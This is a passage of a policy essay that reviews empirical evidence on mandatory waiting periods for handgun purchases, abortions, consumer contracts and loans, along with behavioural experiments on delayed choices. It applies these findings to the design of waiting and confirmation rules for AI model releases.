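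In April 2026, Goh and colleagues found that states with waiting periods had a 13 percent lower rate of gun suicide. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent Firearm Suicides* notes that the study's design can't show whether waiting periods caused the difference. States with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns anyway.

| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides |
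|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | 7 to 11% fewer | 17% fewer by gun |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady years | 6% fewer | 17% fewer by gun |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2 to 5% fewer | No significant change |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms* | 2% fewer (range: 9% fewer to 6% more) | 1% fewer by gun (range: 13% fewer to 14% more) |
| Arnold and Priestley | About 5% fewer | Not given |
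| Hadah and colleagues | 12% fewer | Not studied |
| Goh and colleagues | 13% fewer (association only) | Not given |

All the estimates show fewer suicides, and a reduction of a few percent seems likely. The effect on homicides could be large or close to zero.

### Cooling, background checks or fewer guns

A waiting period for handguns might save lives because a crisis passes, because the police have time to discover that the buyer is legally barred from owning a gun, or because the delay puts some people off buying one. If the benefit comes from the background check, copying the wait without the check would achieve nothing.

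Luca and colleagues include background checks as a separate term in their equation, so β should leave out the effect of having a check, but it could still include the effect of having more time for one. Under federal law, a dealer may generally hand over the gun if the FBI hasn't finished the check within three business days, which is a form of deemed approval. Giffords reports that more than 3,500 people a year who are not allowed to own a gun get one this way. A ten-day wait would stop some of these sales by giving the FBI more time to finish, even if no buyer cooled off.

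Edwards and colleagues could not test the "fewer guns" explanation directly, because nobody has a good count of American guns over time. They found that waits of a week or more had no added benefit over shorter ones, the shortest of which was 48 hours. This fits the cooling explanation, because in research they cite, 70 percent of people who survived a nearly fatal suicide attempt had deliberated for less than an hour. But the effect continued for a while after states repealed their waits, when buyers could again take a gun home the same day. Cooling can't explain that, but a smaller stock of guns could, and so could buyers not having heard about the repeal.

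By contrast, Hadah and colleagues find fewer suicides with each additional day of waiting. Their estimates have other problems, so this finding is weak support for longer waits.

The share of gun suicides that involve newly bought guns limits how many a cooling-off period could prevent. In a study of cases in Tennessee and Washington State that Edwards and colleagues cite, about 5 percent of the people who killed themselves with a gun had obtained it within the previous two weeks. In New Hampshire, at least 8 percent had bought or rented it within a week. If those figures are typical, a wait that prevented every such death would reduce gun suicides by about 5 to 8 percent. An effect of 2 to 5 percent is therefore plausible, but 12 percent would need additional explanation.

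A similar calculation casts doubt on the homicide figure. Around 80 percent of criminal offenders report getting their guns through private or illegal channels, where a gun shop's waiting period doesn't apply. If killers get their guns the same way, a 17 percent fall would mean preventing nearly all gun homicides by the remaining fifth, most of whom presumably hadn't bought the gun that week. However, Luca and colleagues also counted permit systems that cover private sales, which would affect more people.

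If impulsiveness explains the effect, young people should benefit most. NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* summarizes work by Donohue, Cai and Ravi, who found that purchase delays substantially reduced suicide among adults under 35. Hadah and colleagues report the largest percentage fall among people over 55, but that estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance.

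A waiting period doesn't stop everyone who buys a gun in a crisis. *Handgun ownership and suicide in California* (2020) linked the state's records of gun sales to its death records. California has a ten-day wait, but roughly one in seven of the study's 1,200 handgun suicides among owners came within a month of the purchase, according to STAT (2020). Those buyers kept their intention through the ten days or formed it soon afterward. Most of the other deaths came more than a year after the purchase, when no waiting period could have made a direct difference.

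Critics of these laws worry most about people who need a gun to defend themselves. Swanson and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million first-time handgun buyers in California. GVPedia's *Research Rewind*, a newsletter from another group that favors stricter laws, reports that between 2004 and 2021 no buyer or member of a buyer's household died by homicide during the ten-day wait. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a million people waiting ten days each amounts to only about 27,000 years of waiting. At 5 homicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly California's rate, one would expect only one or two deaths among the buyers if they faced average risk. The finding also leaves out nonfatal assaults. Minnesota addresses the problem by letting a police chief or sheriff waive part of the wait for someone whose life is under threat.

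### Utah's 72-hour abortion wait

In May 2012 Utah began to require 72 hours between an in-person information visit and an abortion. Sarah Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recruited 500 women at such visits in four clinics. The women filled in a survey at the visit, and the researchers telephoned them about three weeks later and reached 309. ANSIRH, the research group behind the study, reports what had happened to them by then:

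| Outcome | Share of the 309 women |
|---|---|
| Had an abortion | 86% |
| No longer seeking one | 8% |
| Had miscarried or had not been pregnant | 3% |
| Still seeking one | 2% |
| Still deciding | One woman |
| Past the clinic's time limit | One woman |

The 8 percent is an upper limit on how many of these women changed their minds because of the wait, since some would have done so anyway. Earlier studies of clinics with a wait of at most two hours found that 2 to 7 percent of the women who came for an abortion didn't have one, whatever the reason. In Utah, about 14 percent had not had one after three weeks. The difference suggests that the law had some effect, but the clinics and the women also differed, and the researchers lost touch with nearly two-fifths of the Utah group. Women who decided to continue the pregnancy may have been more or less willing to take the follow-up call than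 the others.

Roberts and colleagues also asked the women how the information visit and the 72-hour wait had affected their certainty. The visit made no difference to 63 percent of them, and the wait made no difference to 74 percent. Most of those whose certainty changed became more certain. So the visit, where a woman could ask questions and see the clinic, affected more women than the wait did, and neither caused widespread doubt.

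Women waited eight days on average instead of the three the law required, because they had to get a second appointment and arrange their lives around it. They paid about 10 percent more for the abortion, and 6 percent had to tell someone they wouldn't otherwise have told.

Steve Eliason, the legislator who sponsored the law, told KQED that nobody had expected every woman to change her mind, and that the law was worthwhile even if it helped only a few. He also questioned the study because it did not name one of its funders. The researchers' figures don't refute his main point. Whether a few changed decisions justify a delay for everyone depends on how one values those decisions, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights value them in opposite ways.

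### Separating time from the extra trip

The Utah law required both a wait and a second trip. If fewer women have abortions under such a law, some may have changed their minds, while others may have still wanted an abortion but been unable to get the day off work.

Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, studied a 2015 Tennessee law that required in-person counseling at least 48 hours before an abortion. They compared Tennessee with other states before and after the change. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose by 48 to 73 percent. The total number of abortions seems to have fallen, but that result was less conclusive.

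The two-day wait alone could hardly have caused such a large shift, because it would affect only women already within two days of the second trimester. Delays in getting two appointments, as in Utah, are a much more likely cause. But Tennessee introduced the wait and the extra trip together, so we can't tell from Tennessee alone how much each contributed.

Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, used the fact that states have written their laws differently. Some require the woman to receive counseling in person and then return. Others let her receive the information by telephone, by mail or online, so that she has to wait but needs only one trip. In principle, the effect of travel can be found by subtraction:

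effect of the extra trip = effect of two-trip laws − effect of one-trip laws

Myers found that two-trip laws reduced the abortion rate among a state's residents by about 9 percent, increased second-trimester abortions by about 19 percent, and increased births by about 1.5 percent. One-trip laws had little measurable effect. If time to reflect had changed many decisions, one-trip laws should have reduced abortions too.

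The subtraction works only if the two groups of states are otherwise comparable, and states that require a second trip may also restrict abortion in other ways. The data could also be too noisy to show a small effect of time. Still, together with the answers from Utah, this is fairly good evidence that the extra trip prevented many more abortions than the time to think did.

Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the wait from the effect of the extra trip for gun purchases. Edwards and colleagues mention that in some states buyers have to return to the shop to collect the gun after completing the purchase. The second trip may discourage people who were only slightly interested, much as a confirmation requirement would. Part of the effect that researchers attribute to cooling off may therefore come from inconvenience. A state could test this by letting dealers deliver guns to buyers'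 homes after the wait, though few people would probably support the experiment.

### Impulsive and settled decisions

A decision is impulsive here if the person would drop it after a short wait without learning anything new, and settled if they would keep it. Suicide and abortion are both irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't explain why a delay seems to change more decisions about suicide than about abortion. A suicidal crisis may last less than a day. A woman who comes to a clinic for an abortion has usually thought about her decision already, and three more days tend to leave it unchanged or make her more certain.

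A delay matters so much in a suicidal crisis partly because attempts with a gun are much more likely to be fatal than attempts overall. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* puts the fatality rate of attempts with a gun at about 90 percent. Edwards and colleagues cite a rate of 9 percent for all methods, and note that most people who survive an attempt later die of something other than suicide. The wait would have saved few people if those who couldn't get a gun had gone on to use an equally deadly method.

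A waiting period also works only if the person has no other convenient way to act on the impulse. Edwards and colleagues found the largest effect in states with relatively few background checks per person, which probably have fewer guns. Where guns are plentiful, a person in a crisis may already own one or be able to borrow one. Edwards and colleagues caution that these comparisons rest on few states.

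One can put this into a simple inequality. Let *i* be the share of proposals that are impulsive and *f* the share of those impulses that fade during the wait. *L* is the loss avoided each time that happens, and *C* is the average cost of waiting per proposal. Leaving aside any new information, the wait is worthwhile if

i·f·L > C

Suppose, hypothetically, that one handgun buyer in 10,000 is in a suicidal crisis that would end in death, and that half of these crises would fade during the wait. The wait would then save one life per 20,000 purchases. Hadah and colleagues value a life at $13.7 million, an official US Department of Transportation figure, so the benefit would be about $685 per purchase. The rule could be worthwhile even if it changed almost no buyers' decisions.

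The same calculation is impossible for abortion without taking a side, because people disagree about whether a woman who changes her mind has avoided a loss or suffered one. Researchers can count how many decisions changed and measure the burdens of the delay, but judging whether the decisions improved requires an agreed standard, which exists for suicide but not for abortion.

### What carries over to AI releases

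A planned launch of a frontier model looks more like a settled decision than an impulse. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the limited preview, and it is hard to imagine another ten days of reflection weakening the company's wish to sell the model. A wait might be useful for testing, but then it should be judged by what the testers find.

The invented figures from the simple model of waiting illustrate the same point. With a 5 percent chance of a $2 billion loss, dropping a launch avoids an expected loss of $100 million. Ten days of delay cost $10 million. For cooling off alone to justify the wait, at least one in ten launches would have to be proposed on an impulse that faded within those ten days.

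Some changes to AI systems are more impulsive. An employee who edits a chatbot's instructions at 3 a.m., as someone at xAI did in May 2025, might reconsider within hours. An executive who hears on a Saturday that a rival has released something may want to launch an unfinished feature on Monday. If such haste fades as quickly as the gun research suggests a crisis can, a wait of a day or two might capture most of the benefit with little downside. This is a guess by analogy, since the research concerns people in despair rather than engineers under pressure. The haste may also not fade at all if the executive is in a lasting race for customers.

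A company could limit the short wait to unplanned changes, for example by requiring 48 hours for any change that was not on a written schedule a week earlier. Staff would soon learn to put everything on the schedule, including things they had not thought about much, so somebody would have to check that each entry described a real plan.

The finding about state borders has a rough parallel in AI. A waiting period in one country has less effect if users there can get a similar model from a company elsewhere, or if the developer can launch abroad first. The finding about guns already at home also has a rough parallel, because companies can use new models internally before release.

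The abortion studies also suggest that anyone evaluating an AI waiting period should separate its effect from that of other requirements. Suppose a regulator introduces a 30-day wait together with a long application form and a fee, and the number of new models falls by 9 percent. Developers might have reconsidered and withdrawn their weaker proposals, or the form might have stopped small companies, including some with good models, while OpenAI and Google paid specialists to fill it in. To tell the difference, the regulator would need a comparison like Myers's, between developers who only have to wait and developers who have to both wait and apply.

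Even a well-designed comparison would struggle to detect the effect of an AI waiting period, because there are so few cases. Researchers can, with difficulty, detect a change of a few percent in gun suicides because the United States has more than 20,000 a year. The GovAI study of European delays covered only 375 releases by four large companies over eight years. If 5 percent of such releases went seriously wrong, there would be about 19 failures, and a rule that prevented one in ten of them would prevent about two, too few to distinguish from chance.

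## Consumer contracts and fast loans

Handgun laws make people wait for what they have bought, but consumer law more often lets a sale go through at once and gives the buyer a few days to cancel. Some reformers want a sale to lapse instead unless the buyer confirms it after a wait. A third design leaves the buyer's decision alone and delays delivery, as a Mexican lender did unintentionally. There is evidence on all three designs, and much of it concerns what happens when people do nothing.

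### The right to cancel

Door-to-door sellers in 1960s America had a reputation for pressure and deceit. In one company's script for selling a camera, the salesperson first quoted $9.97 a year and ended by asking for $9.97 a month for 15 months. Customers at home couldn't walk away from a seller as they could in a shop. Since 1974, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has given buyers three days to cancel most sales made at home. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 gives the same right to people who take out certain loans secured on their homes.

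The House of Representatives originally wanted lenders to disclose the terms of those loans three days before the deal, which would have been closer to a waiting period. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports that negotiators from the two chambers changed this to a right to cancel afterward without giving a reason.

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, nearly all home improvement contractors. Two hundred answered questions, and 155 of those gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of the 155, 35 percent said buyers never canceled within the three-day cancellation period, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported that 10 percent or more of their buyers canceled.

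Earlier studies that Sovern reviews found much the same. In 1969, only seven of about 45 Connecticut dealers said any customer had used the state's one-day right to cancel. A 1981 survey for the FTC questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something the rule covered, and none had used it to cancel. In a companion survey of direct-selling companies, buyers had canceled about 0.3 percent of contracts within three days.

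Perhaps most buyers were happy. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78 percent were very satisfied, and hardly anyone was unhappy within the three days. But more than four-fifths of the buyers had not received the goods by then, so they had little chance to be disappointed with them. The rule may also have made sellers behave better, although Sovern doubts that something as rare as a cancellation would deter a dishonest seller.

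Recent Australian figures make it look less likely that buyers are generally satisfied. Australians have ten business days to cancel a purchase that began with an uninvited sales approach. The national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, reviewed such sales in 2026, and its *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* reports that about 40 percent of people who had bought this way in the past two years had regretted a purchase. Some presumably regretted it only after the ten days. Others may not have known they could cancel, since only 63 percent of buyers said the salesperson had mentioned the cancellation period.

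Buyers seem more likely to use their right to cancel when sellers mention it in conversation. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of sellers who gave only a written notice said that nobody ever canceled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller who didn't mention it said that doing so might "induce a cancellation". But the sellers chose whether to speak, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A contractor with five customers a year is also more likely to report no cancellations than one with five hundred. Even among sellers who mentioned the right, fewer than half reported that 1 percent or more of their buyers canceled.

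A right to cancel can also make people more willing to sign. Paul Harrison, a marketing researcher at Deakin University in Melbourne, told The New Daily (2016) that sellers deliberately use it this way, because a customer who signs on the spot is less likely to back out later. When Sovern asked sellers whether the right made buyers more willing to buy, 31 percent said yes and 58 percent said no. The option to roll back a model could have a similar effect at an AI company. A manager with doubts about a new model may approve it because the company can go back to the old one, and then find that nobody wants to propose going back.

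More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. This low cost may partly explain why the right has lasted. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that supporters of such rights found new justifications for them over time, and that the rights did not owe their survival to solving the problems they were meant to solve.

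### The Deakin experiment

Harrison and his colleague Josh Newton compared a right to cancel with a confirmation requirement in an online experiment. WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report that argues for stricter rules on uninvited selling, describes the experiment. The researchers gave 759 people a choice between $2 at once and $1 plus a chance to win $25. They then randomly divided the 240 who chose the gamble into four groups of 60.

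| Group | What people could do within 48 hours | Share who ended up with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 100% |
| Right to cancel | Switch to the $2 | 100% |
| Confirmation with a reminder | Answer an email to keep the gamble | 30% |
| Confirmation without a reminder | Send an email to keep the gamble | 0% |

All 240 people had made the same choice and were randomly assigned a rule, so their wishes should have been about the same in each group. Yet the share who got the gamble ranged from 100% to 0%.

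Accounts differ on what the 30 percent did. *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), a brief from Consumer Action Law Centre, the campaign group that commissioned the study, says they switched to the $2 and infers that the $2 was the better option for them. WEstjustice says they confirmed their original choice. WEstjustice's account fits the study's design better, because anyone who ignored the email got the $2 automatically.

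The experiment shows that few people will send an email when about a dollar is at stake. If WEstjustice is right, the experiment doesn't show that people stuck with a worse option, because the gamble is worth more than $2 on average if the chance of winning is above 4 percent, and neither account gives the odds. The groups were also small. If 5 percent of people would normally cancel, a group of 60 would still have no cancellations about one time in twenty.

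### Sales that lapse without confirmation

Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, proposes that a contract signed at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime, and so could not pressure them into confirming. However, the proposal closely resembles the version of his experiment in which nobody confirmed.

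A family that wants solar panels has a much stronger reason to call than someone who might lose a dollar. Some sales that both sides wanted would still fall through, so WEstjustice suggests starting with a trial limited to solar panels. An automatic reminder from someone other than the seller might save some of those sales without bringing back the sales pressure.

Australia already has a similar rule for vocational student loans, which it introduced after colleges used misleading sales tactics to sign up many students. Since January 2016, colleges have had to wait two business days after a student enrolls before accepting a loan request. WEstjustice considers the rule an effective filter that has not stopped all trade.

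In July 2026, the ACCC recommended replacing the ten-day right to cancel with a confirmation requirement. The buyer would have to confirm the purchase separately from the sales conversation, and the seller could not take payment until then. By then, the group that had commissioned the Deakin study wanted a complete ban on uninvited selling. In *ACCC releases blistering report on harms*, the chief executive of Consumer Action Law Centre objects that the new rule would depend on salespeople who already break the law. A salesperson willing to hide the right to cancel may also be willing to coach a buyer through the confirmation. But a seller who hid the confirmation requirement would lose the sale, whereas hiding the right to cancel helps the seller.

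Sellers may also change their prices. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) models a company whose customers are sometimes keen on its product and sometimes not, and who may wrongly expect their present mood to last. Without a cooling-off rule, the company may do best to charge a high price that only keen customers will pay. If customers must confirm later, only those who are keen both times will pay it. That is a quarter of customers if half are keen on any given day and their moods on the two days are independent. The company then has more reason to cut its price until unenthusiastic customers buy too.

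A right to return the product protects customers from regret, because they decide whether to keep it once they know what it is worth to them. But the company can then charge the keenest customers more. Michel and Stenzel conclude that neither rule is always better for consumers. In an AI company, a confirmation requirement could work like the price cut, because a team that has to win approval on two different days has a reason to propose a version that a skeptical colleague would accept.

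### Slower loans in Mexico

A delay can also change what people do after a decision, even if they stick to it. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina studied an online lender in Mexico that offered $75 to $150 for between a week and a month, at annual rates of up to 479 percent. The lender advertised loans in "minutes", but its staff sent approved loans to the bank in batches, two to four times a day, and an application that just missed one batch waited for the next. The batch times varied from day to day and borrowers didn't know about them, so they couldn't time their applications to shorten the wait.

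The study compares people who applied shortly before a cutoff with people who applied shortly after it. The two groups should be alike except that the second waited longer for the money. The equation is

R = β₁·d + β₂·P + β₃·d·P + δ·X + ε

Here *R* is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise, *d* is the time between the cutoff and the application, and *P* is 1 if the application came after the cutoff. *X* stands for the borrower's characteristics and the hour, weekday and month of the application, and ε for everything left over. β₂ measures the sudden change in repayment at the cutoff. The researchers had to infer the cutoffs from the payment records. They left out applications from the 20 minutes after each cutoff because unusually many of them were slow to process.

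Across 11,512 loans, missing a batch delayed delivery by 9.8 hours, roughly doubling the wait, and raised repayment by 5.6 percentage points. Since about 27 percent of borrowers defaulted overall, this means defaults fell by about a fifth. The true increase in repayment could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

Borrowers rejected only about 2.5 percent of approved loans before delivery, and those whose loans came late were no more likely to pay them back immediately. So the delay must mostly have affected how people used or repaid the money.

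Borrowers may have used the extra hours to think or to talk to someone. Repayment rose by 10.8 points among married borrowers but did not measurably change among unmarried ones. The effect was also larger for afternoon applications, which more often had to wait overnight, than for morning ones (7 points versus 2.8). A spouse who heard about the loan that evening could have questioned the purchase or offered to help repay it. These comparisons are only suggestive because they divide the sample into small groups.

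Other explanations make the delay look less beneficial. A borrower who couldn't wait might have gone to another lender and later used that money to repay the first loan. The Mexican company would then have recorded the loan as repaid, while the borrower ended up deeper in debt. Or the need may have passed before the money came, which left it unspent and easy to return. In that case, the delay would have helped someone who wanted to bet on that evening's football match, but harmed a courier who lost a day's work because he couldn't repair his motorcycle. The lender had no data on how people used the loans, and Burlando and colleagues leave open whether borrowers were better off.

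An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by counting incidents. If a waiting period halved the number of harmful answers from one company's chatbot, the reason might be better testing, or users might have moved to a competitor whose failures the regulator didn't count.

The lender probably made more money on the delayed loans. Burlando and colleagues also found no sign that delayed borrowers were less likely to come back. But those borrowers had expected fast money and didn't know their loans would be late. If the company had advertised an overnight wait, some would probably have gone elsewhere, which is an argument for applying any such wait to all lenders.

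People also resent a delay more when they know the government imposed it. Sovern recalls a 1974 law that barred Americans from completing a home purchase until at least 12 days after they received certain disclosures. Some purchases took much longer, possibly because lenders stalled to discredit the law. Angry home buyers surrounded a senator at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Congress later amended the law, and by 2013 the minimum was one business day.

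### Objecting and confirming in AI approvals

Connecticut buyers had one day to cancel and most Americans have had three, but few in either group cancelled. In the Deakin experiment everyone had the same 48 hours, and the result depended on what would happen if they did nothing. People who are inclined to leave things as they are will mostly do so however long the wait is. Extra days can still help if something new arrives in that time, such as the vacuum cleaner or safety test results, but only if somebody acts on it.

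Suppose an AI company has a ten-day wait for changes to its chatbot. It could let a change take effect on day ten unless someone objects, or let the change lapse unless the safety lead confirms it. If the safety lead is busy or unsure, the change goes ahead under the first rule and stops under the second. The first rule resembles deemed approval by a regulator, or the practice in some software projects of treating silence as consent. It would have done little to stop the April 2025 update to GPT-4o if the testers' doubts were as vague as OpenAI says.

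Let *b* be the share of proposed changes that are bad, and *o* the chance that someone objects to a bad one. Under a confirmation requirement, *s* is the chance that the reviewer confirms a bad change anyway, and *m* the chance that the reviewer confirms a good one. A bad change does harm *H*, and a good change that lapses costs *B*. If nobody objects to good changes, the confirmation requirement is better when

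b·(1 − o − s)·H > (1 − b)·(1 − m)·B

Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 100 proposals are bad. If a bad change has a 20 percent chance of drawing an objection, four of the five take effect under the objection rule. If reviewers must instead confirm each change, and they confirm 30 percent of bad changes and 98 percent of good ones, then on average 1.5 bad changes take effect and about two good ones lapse.

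Those two good changes are probably not lost for long. A shopper may forget about a confirmation email, but a team that earns a bonus for launching a model will notice if the launch doesn't happen, and can propose it again. This makes *B* small and favors a confirmation requirement. Because of the bonus, the team will also press the safety lead to confirm, much as a salesperson would press a hesitant buyer. The company could borrow Harrison's ban on contact by sending the reviewer an automatic reminder and allowing the team to answer questions but not ask for a decision.

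The reviewer may also come to confirm everything out of habit. In an experiment that Sovern cites, many people signed a consent form without skimming it. The researchers then told them that the form was a fake that had obliged them to give electric shocks and do push-ups. When the researchers handed out the real form, a third of the participants still signed without reading it. A safety lead who gets 40 confirmation requests a week is unlikely to do much better. In the invented example, the confirmation requirement has no advantage over the objection rule once reviewers confirm 80 percent of bad changes, because four of the five bad changes then take effect under either rule.

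Someone who has already approved a change is particularly likely to approve it again. Sovern reviews research in which people became more confident in a choice after making it and tended to ignore signs that it was wrong, so it is better for a different person to confirm the change. The company could ask that person to write down what testers have learned since the first approval, and let the change lapse if the answer is blank. It could also keep the number of requests low by exempting small changes.

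Reviewers can fill in a form as mechanically as they click a button, so the company should also measure how closely they check each change. It could occasionally submit a change with a deliberate flaw, withdraw it if a reviewer confirms it, and count how many of these flawed changes reviewers confirm.

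## Experiments on delayed decisions

A safety lead who must wait ten days before confirming a change may think about it every day or only for two minutes at the end. Studies of gun laws and consumer contracts can't show which of these happens, because those rules also involve second trips, background checks and sales pressure. In an experiment, researchers can change the timing and keep almost everything else the same. Some researchers have also recorded how much of the available time people use.

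### An hour to think about work

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in large tables of zeros and ones. Each table took about a minute. Workers chose how many tables to do in a first one-hour period and how many to leave for a second. They could finish the job by doing 40 in the first period, but postponing tables usually increased the total. On the harshest terms, a worker who postponed all 40 had to do 60 in the second period. The session lasted equally long however workers divided the tables.

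| Group | First hour | Saw the options | Chose | Tables in the first work period, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Work | At the start | At the start | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | Free | At the start | An hour later | 35.4 |
| Delay control | Free | An hour later | An hour later | 29.1 |
| Commitment | Free | At the start | At the start | 31.6 |

The waiting-period group saw its options an hour before choosing and put off the least work. The delay-control group also had a free hour first but saw the options only at the end of it. It chose much as the immediate group did, so the free hour alone didn't make people more patient. The commitment group tests whether people simply plan more sensibly for work that isn't about to begin. Its members chose an hour before the work began but postponed only slightly less than people who chose on the spot.

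The benefit of waiting was small in absolute terms. Under the harshest terms, the average worker who chose immediately ended up with about 44 tables to count in total, compared with about 41 for the average worker who waited. Waiting an hour therefore saved less than three minutes of counting. The wait was little burden, since people could cook or watch television during it.

Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where nobody could use a phone or ask for advice, and found a similar effect. Right after choosing, participants answered questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and those who had waited did no better. The wait seems to have helped only with the decision they knew was coming.

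A third experiment took place at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers gave 258 customers a coupon for one bag of flour. The coupon gained a bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Among customers who could use the coupon at once, 25 percent took the single bag. Among those who first had to wait a day, only 9 percent took one bag at the earliest opportunity. But the first group was already in the shop, while the second had to come back, so convenience may explain part of the difference.

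If testers hand over their report on day ten, the safety lead is in the same position as the delay-control group, because she has waited with nothing to think about. The company should give her the final version and the available evidence on day one, even if more results will follow.

### Anger and low offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, apparently out of anger, although this costs them money. If anger fades, a pause should reduce rejections.

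Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play an ultimatum game over €10. Half of the responders answered the offer immediately, and the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Those who answered immediately accepted none of the €1 offers and 16 percent of the €2 offers, while those who waited accepted 66 and 75 percent. The exact percentages are imprecise because each group had only 42 responders, and not all of them got a low offer. Still, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

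*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a much smaller effect from a 24-hour delay in an online experiment with 1,250 people. The proposer could offer an equal split or keep eight of ten units. Responders answered, and 24 hours later they got an unexpected chance to change their answer. One version of the experiment paid in cash. The other paid in lottery tickets that had the same average value but offered €500 prizes, to make the stakes feel higher.

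| Version | Unfair offers | Rejected at first | Rejected a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 43% | 39% |
| Lottery | 112 | 28% | 21% |

In the lottery version, 11 people switched to accepting and three switched to rejecting. Oechssler and colleagues count this as significant on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. In the cash version, nine people switched one way and six the other. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when stakes are high, but a net change of eight people in the lottery version and three in the cash version is weak evidence for that.

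The two experiments also tested different rules. Grimm and Mengel made participants wait before giving their first answer. Oechssler and colleagues offered something closer to a cooling-off right, which let participants reverse a decision they had already made. Few did so, as is also the case with consumer contracts.

Other results make it harder to say that time simply calms people down. Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer rejected offers after a delay, but no effect in a game where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. In a follow-up, participants felt more satisfied and less disappointed after waiting, but the more satisfied participants were more likely to reject the offer.

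In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (2014), Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues describe the results of eight earlier studies as mixed. In their own experiment, 204 students waited between 1 and 15 seconds before responding to a proposed split. Longer waits made them somewhat more likely to reject a mildly unfair 60–40 split, which is the opposite of a cooling-off effect. They tended to reject a 90–10 split however long they waited.

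It's also unclear that accepting is the better decision. A responder who accepts €1 is a euro richer, but the threat of rejection makes proposers offer more. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, the most profitable offer was €5 without a delay and €1 with one, so the delay rewarded greedy proposers. Similarly, a tester may be rightly angry that a launch team ignored her warning, but no longer object after ten days. A company could prevent this by letting reviewers record an objection immediately and requiring an answer to it even after they have calmed down.

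### Time available and time used

Grimm and Mengel's questionnaire made people wait and also kept them busy. According to a theory that became popular after 2004, distraction itself improves complicated choices, because the unconscious mind keeps working on the problem while the person does something else. If that were true, a reviewer could do other work during the waiting period and still decide better.

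Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested whether 399 psychology students chose better after a distraction than after deliberate thought. Each student saw 12 facts about each of four cars or apartments, for 2.5 seconds per fact. The best option had nine good features and the worst had three. Every student made one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They picked the best option 58 percent of the time after thinking and 62 percent after the puzzles, a difference that chance could easily explain.

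Nieuwenstein and colleagues then pooled 61 experiments and found a small advantage for distraction. It nearly vanished after a correction for small studies that probably went unpublished because they found no benefit. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that publications on the theory have slowly decreased since 2011, but citations have continued to rise.

Half of the students in the experiment had to think for exactly three minutes, and they estimated afterward that they had needed 37 seconds. The others could stop whenever they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The first group chose correctly 59 percent of the time and the others 57 percent, so spending nearly eight times as long made no measurable difference to accuracy. The students had little to do with the extra minutes, since they saw only names and pictures and had to remember the facts.

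The simple model of waiting from the beginning assumed that testers look for flaws throughout the wait. Suppose instead that they work on only *E* of the *T* days. The net value of the wait is then

V = p·r·L·(1 − e^(−kE)) − c·T

With the same invented figures, a ten-day wait gains about $21.6 million if testers work on all ten days, but loses about $0.9 million if they work on only two. A two-day wait with the same two days of work gains $7.1 million. Extending the wait from ten days to 20 would add $10 million in losses unless the testers also did more work. A regulator who sees testers find little in ten days should check how many hours they worked before giving them more time.

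### Discussion in groups

Most companies would have several people review an important release, but the group benefits from what each reviewer knows only if they share it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges compare two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and B has three strengths and six weaknesses. Every judge knows all of A's weaknesses and all of B's strengths, but only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, with a different two for each judge. All three therefore prefer B at first, and they can discover their mistake only by pooling what they know.

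Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups usually fail to uncover it. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when facts were split among members than when every member had all the facts. Professionals have the same difficulty. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The teams were more likely to discuss facts that all three knew, and they raised those facts earlier.

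Financial incentives don't solve the problem either. In an experiment reported by Arkes (2008), group members had the same goals and earned money for a good choice, but the groups still chose the worse option most of the time, mainly because members misremembered information.

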